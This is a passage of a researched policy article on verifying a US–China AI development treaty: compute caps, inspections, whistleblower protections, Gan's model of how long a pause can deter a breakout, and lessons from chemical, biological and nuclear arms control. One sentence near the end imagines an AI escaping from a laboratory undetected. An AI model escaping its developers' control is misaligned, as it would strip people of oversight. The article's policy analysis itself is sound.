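Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Two governments could realistically keep track of that many people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers from both countries about their current work, with someone from each researcher's own government present. They would also notice if many researchers suddenly changed jobs or disappeared from public life.

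Such signs have exposed a secret project before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

Whistleblowers could reveal activity that satellites cannot detect. Scher and colleagues propose voiding any contract that stops employees from reporting violations, and offering informants and their families asylum abroad. But a government can select loyal staff for a secret project and threaten their relatives. The Soviet germ weapons programme was large, yet Western governments could not confirm that it existed until a senior scientist defected in 1989, 14 years after the ban on such weapons took effect.

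A small team could be even harder to find, especially if it was trying to build AI by a new method that needed only ordinary computers. Interviews are probably the best available way to check for such research, but they can't give much assurance that none is happening.

### The treaty proposed in November 2025

Scher and colleagues combine most of these methods in a draft treaty. It sets the following limits on training and chips:

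| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs approval in advance |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only at a declared and monitored site |

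Governments would have 120 days to find their chips and bring them to declared sites, where private owners could keep using them under supervision. Governments would update their lists at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

A company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. A Chinese official could therefore stop a company in California from training a model far smaller than those it already sold, and an American official could do the same to a company in Hangzhou.

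The treaty would also ban research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Without that ban, developers could eventually train dangerous models below the cap. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the draft treaty's governing council. A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council would have to approve every such inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could copy that rule, but its council would need more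 than two members for the rule to work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. Their numerical limits are only best guesses. Existing chips would remain in use, so a country that left the treaty could start training quickly. They considered destroying the chips, which could delay a breakout by a decade or more, but decided the world would lose too much. They also say it is hard to predict whether their measures would stop a secret state project. If another country openly broke the rules, inspectors could only report it. Governments would then have to respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt the project themselves, possibly before it had finished a dangerous model.

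### How long an agreement could last

Inspectors may discover a breakout too late for the other country to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates the time available to respond and finds that it shrinks the longer a pause lasts.

In Gan's main example, one country is six months ahead. If it stopped alone, the other would need 12 months to catch up, because most of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. If both countries paused but kept buying chips, a secret project started after a year would let the follower catch up in 8.6 months. A project started after two years would need only 5.7 months, even though neither country's models had improved.

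Each country gets a payoff of C if both keep the agreement, T if it breaks out of it and the other does not respond in time, R if both race, and S if it waits while the other races. Gan assumes that T > C > R > S. If inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

A country is better off complying if inspectors are likely enough to catch it in time, which requires

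m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. If each unit of m costs a country η (eta), this requires

m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan sets C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1, S = 0.6 and η = 27. Initially, each country has 12 months to respond (w = 12), so the monitoring level m must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or about 0.032. The highest level either country will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is therefore possible, but only while each country has at least 6.9 months to respond. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below that threshold, and the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits.

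The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not start at all if monitoring cost twice as much. If the leader needed two months to restart its own development, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. It could last 25.5 months if the countries also promised to do equal amounts of safety research and could verify this, because cooperation would then be more valuable to both. All of these durations are well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan.

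In Gan's main example, inspectors catch a secret project in time only about a third of the time, which is enough to deter cheating. A government that thought one successful breakout might end its independence would want a much higher chance of detection. Catching nine in ten at the start would require a monitoring level, m, of ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for.

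The example may also be optimistic about the time available. By public test scores, China's best open models are only about three months behind, and Parrack estimates that China has about a ninth of America's compute. With those figures, Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader gives a catch-up time of about 6.8 months. That is slightly too short for the agreement to begin at the example's monitoring cost, but it would be long enough at half that cost. A follower that could learn from the leader would catch up sooner.

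The threat to resume racing must also be believable. In the scenario behind the example, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan finds that at that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, which makes a race less dangerous.

These results depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The model includes the money and effort that monitoring takes, but leaves out false alarms and the damage a country might suffer by showing inspectors its secrets. It also assumes that temporarily losing the lead is a disaster in itself. Without that assumption, a breakout by the follower would matter less, because in the main example the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the planned pause ends.

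The countries could buy fewer chips, which should make the agreement last longer. In Gan's model, it lasts 18.9 months if compute doubles every six months, but only 10.9 if compute doubles every three. Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow a limit on annual chip production for much the same reason. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another proposal, from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Each country would control a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or build its own new data centres in a third country, such as Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China. If the agreement collapsed, each could then destroy the other's new computing power without attacking its territory.

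### Whose secrets the inspectors would see

Governments can pass laws that open private laboratories to inspectors. Congress did this for American chemical companies in 1998, when it let officials obtain a warrant if a company refused an international inspection. A government that hid a training run at a private company would also need the company's suppliers and customers to keep quiet.

The companies would object mainly that inspectors might steal their trade secrets. Anthropic has accused Chinese competitors of copying its models through fraudulent accounts, so it is unlikely to want a Chinese official to read its training code. The draft treaty's ban on inspectors taking away data or storage devices is meant to limit this risk, but inspectors could still remember what they had read.

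A state project has a single owner, which can declare all its chips and order its staff to cooperate. If inspectors found a violation, the government could not blame a rogue company. But if the project also worked for the armed forces, it would contain military secrets, giving the government a good reason to keep foreign inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman, political scientists cited by Gan, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove a country is complying may also show its enemies where it is weak.

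The draft treaty also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and relies more on automatic monitoring there. If the Pentagon took over the leading American laboratories, the country's most important data centres might therefore become the hardest to inspect. Employees would also need permission to discuss classified work with a foreign interviewer.

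A state project could restart faster than a private company. In Gan's example, each month that the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. A government with its own idle chips could order a restart at once, while a company that had rented its chips to customers would have to take them back. But the ability to restart quickly would also let a state project break the agreement quickly, which would worry the other country.

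Inspectors have monitored state-owned and private plants under the same treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned medium-range missiles in 1987, each gained the right to station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, belonged to the state, while the American one, in Magna, Utah, belonged to Hercules, a private company. Inspectors did not have to enter either plant to check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Ownership made little difference because everyone knew what a missile looked like and it could leave only by the gate. Watching the gate would not catch a trained model, which can be sent out over a network.

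### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best evidence that foreign inspectors can work inside private industry. Its inspectors have made more than 3,000 visits to industrial sites. American chemical companies helped negotiators plan the inspections, and the rules let a company cover equipment or switch off screens unrelated to weapons.

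The convention opened military sites too. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed that governments had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But those governments had already decided to give the weapons up, so they had few secrets left to protect. Congress was more cautious about sites that might still matter to national security. The 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten it, and forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory abroad.

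The worst known violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention were by states. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the treaty organisation later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Companies have little reason to make nerve gas unless a government wants some, so this record doesn't show that private owners are more honest. But it does suggest that routine inspections of private plants leave violations by states, the greater danger, largely unchecked. Challenge inspections were meant to address this, but no member appears ever to have requested one.

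Governments had much less success with germ weapons. In the 1990s Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Russian officials toured plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, and Western officials visited civilian institutes in Russia, but the three governments never agreed on how to inspect military laboratories, which stayed closed.

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put defence research and companies' secrets at risk. The American drug industry had also opposed routine visits. Weeks later, the press revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon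 had assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed.

The Nevada plant was meant for defence, but it also supported the American argument that inspectors could miss a real weapons plant. A germ laboratory can be small, and its staff can destroy a culture in hours and grow another from a single vial. Making chemical weapons takes much larger plants and tonnes of material.

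A large training run for a frontier AI model needs a huge building and thousands of traceable chips, so inspecting one would be more like inspecting a chemical plant. A finished model or a better algorithm is harder to monitor because, like germs, it is easy to copy and hide. Inspectors could therefore most plausibly check a cap on very large training runs, in either private or state laboratories. A ban on AI research would face most of the problems that defeated the proposed verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

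In both treaties, military secrecy was a bigger obstacle than private ownership. Drug companies also helped defeat the biological protocol, so private owners can prevent inspections too if they have enough influence. But a legislature can overrule a company, while nobody could force the American or Russian armed forces to open their laboratories to a rival. A civilian state project might avoid this problem, since international inspectors already monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, many of them state-owned.

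### From an incident channel to a freeze

Amodei has supported four kinds of international arrangement in 2026, and each would be harder to agree on and check than the one before. The easiest is a channel for governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The next is a set of common safety standards and limits among democracies, which mostly trust one another's regulators. In June Amodei proposed that such a coalition share chips among its members and deny them to outsiders, so a member that broke the rules could lose access to them. A limited agreement with authoritarian states would be harder, because it could cover only what each side could check. The hardest is the verifiable global freeze that he said in December he would support.

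Export controls on AI chips have mixed effects on the two harder agreements. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to admit inspectors. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreigners would find harder to count.

The United States and China have agreed only on the easiest kind of cooperation. President Trump and President Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the White House and China's State Council both announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet in November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Officials had discussed a system for reporting incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust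 deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

The channel does not include verification. Neither country has to declare its chips, admit inspectors or slow anything down, so there is no promise for the other to check. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

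Verification also depends on countries reporting their own problems. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. An AI that escaped from a laboratory might leave no such trace abroad, or none that anyone could connect with its developer.

A communication channel can still be useful in a crisis, and it gives officials a reason to talk regularly. But inspections may come much later. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, and American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile bases until 1988.

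IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. The two governments could begin with an experiment in which each runs harmless jobs in one of its data centres to see whether the other's inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. A commercial data centre with no secret work would be the easiest place to start. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar for nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a blast. They agreed on new inspection rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.
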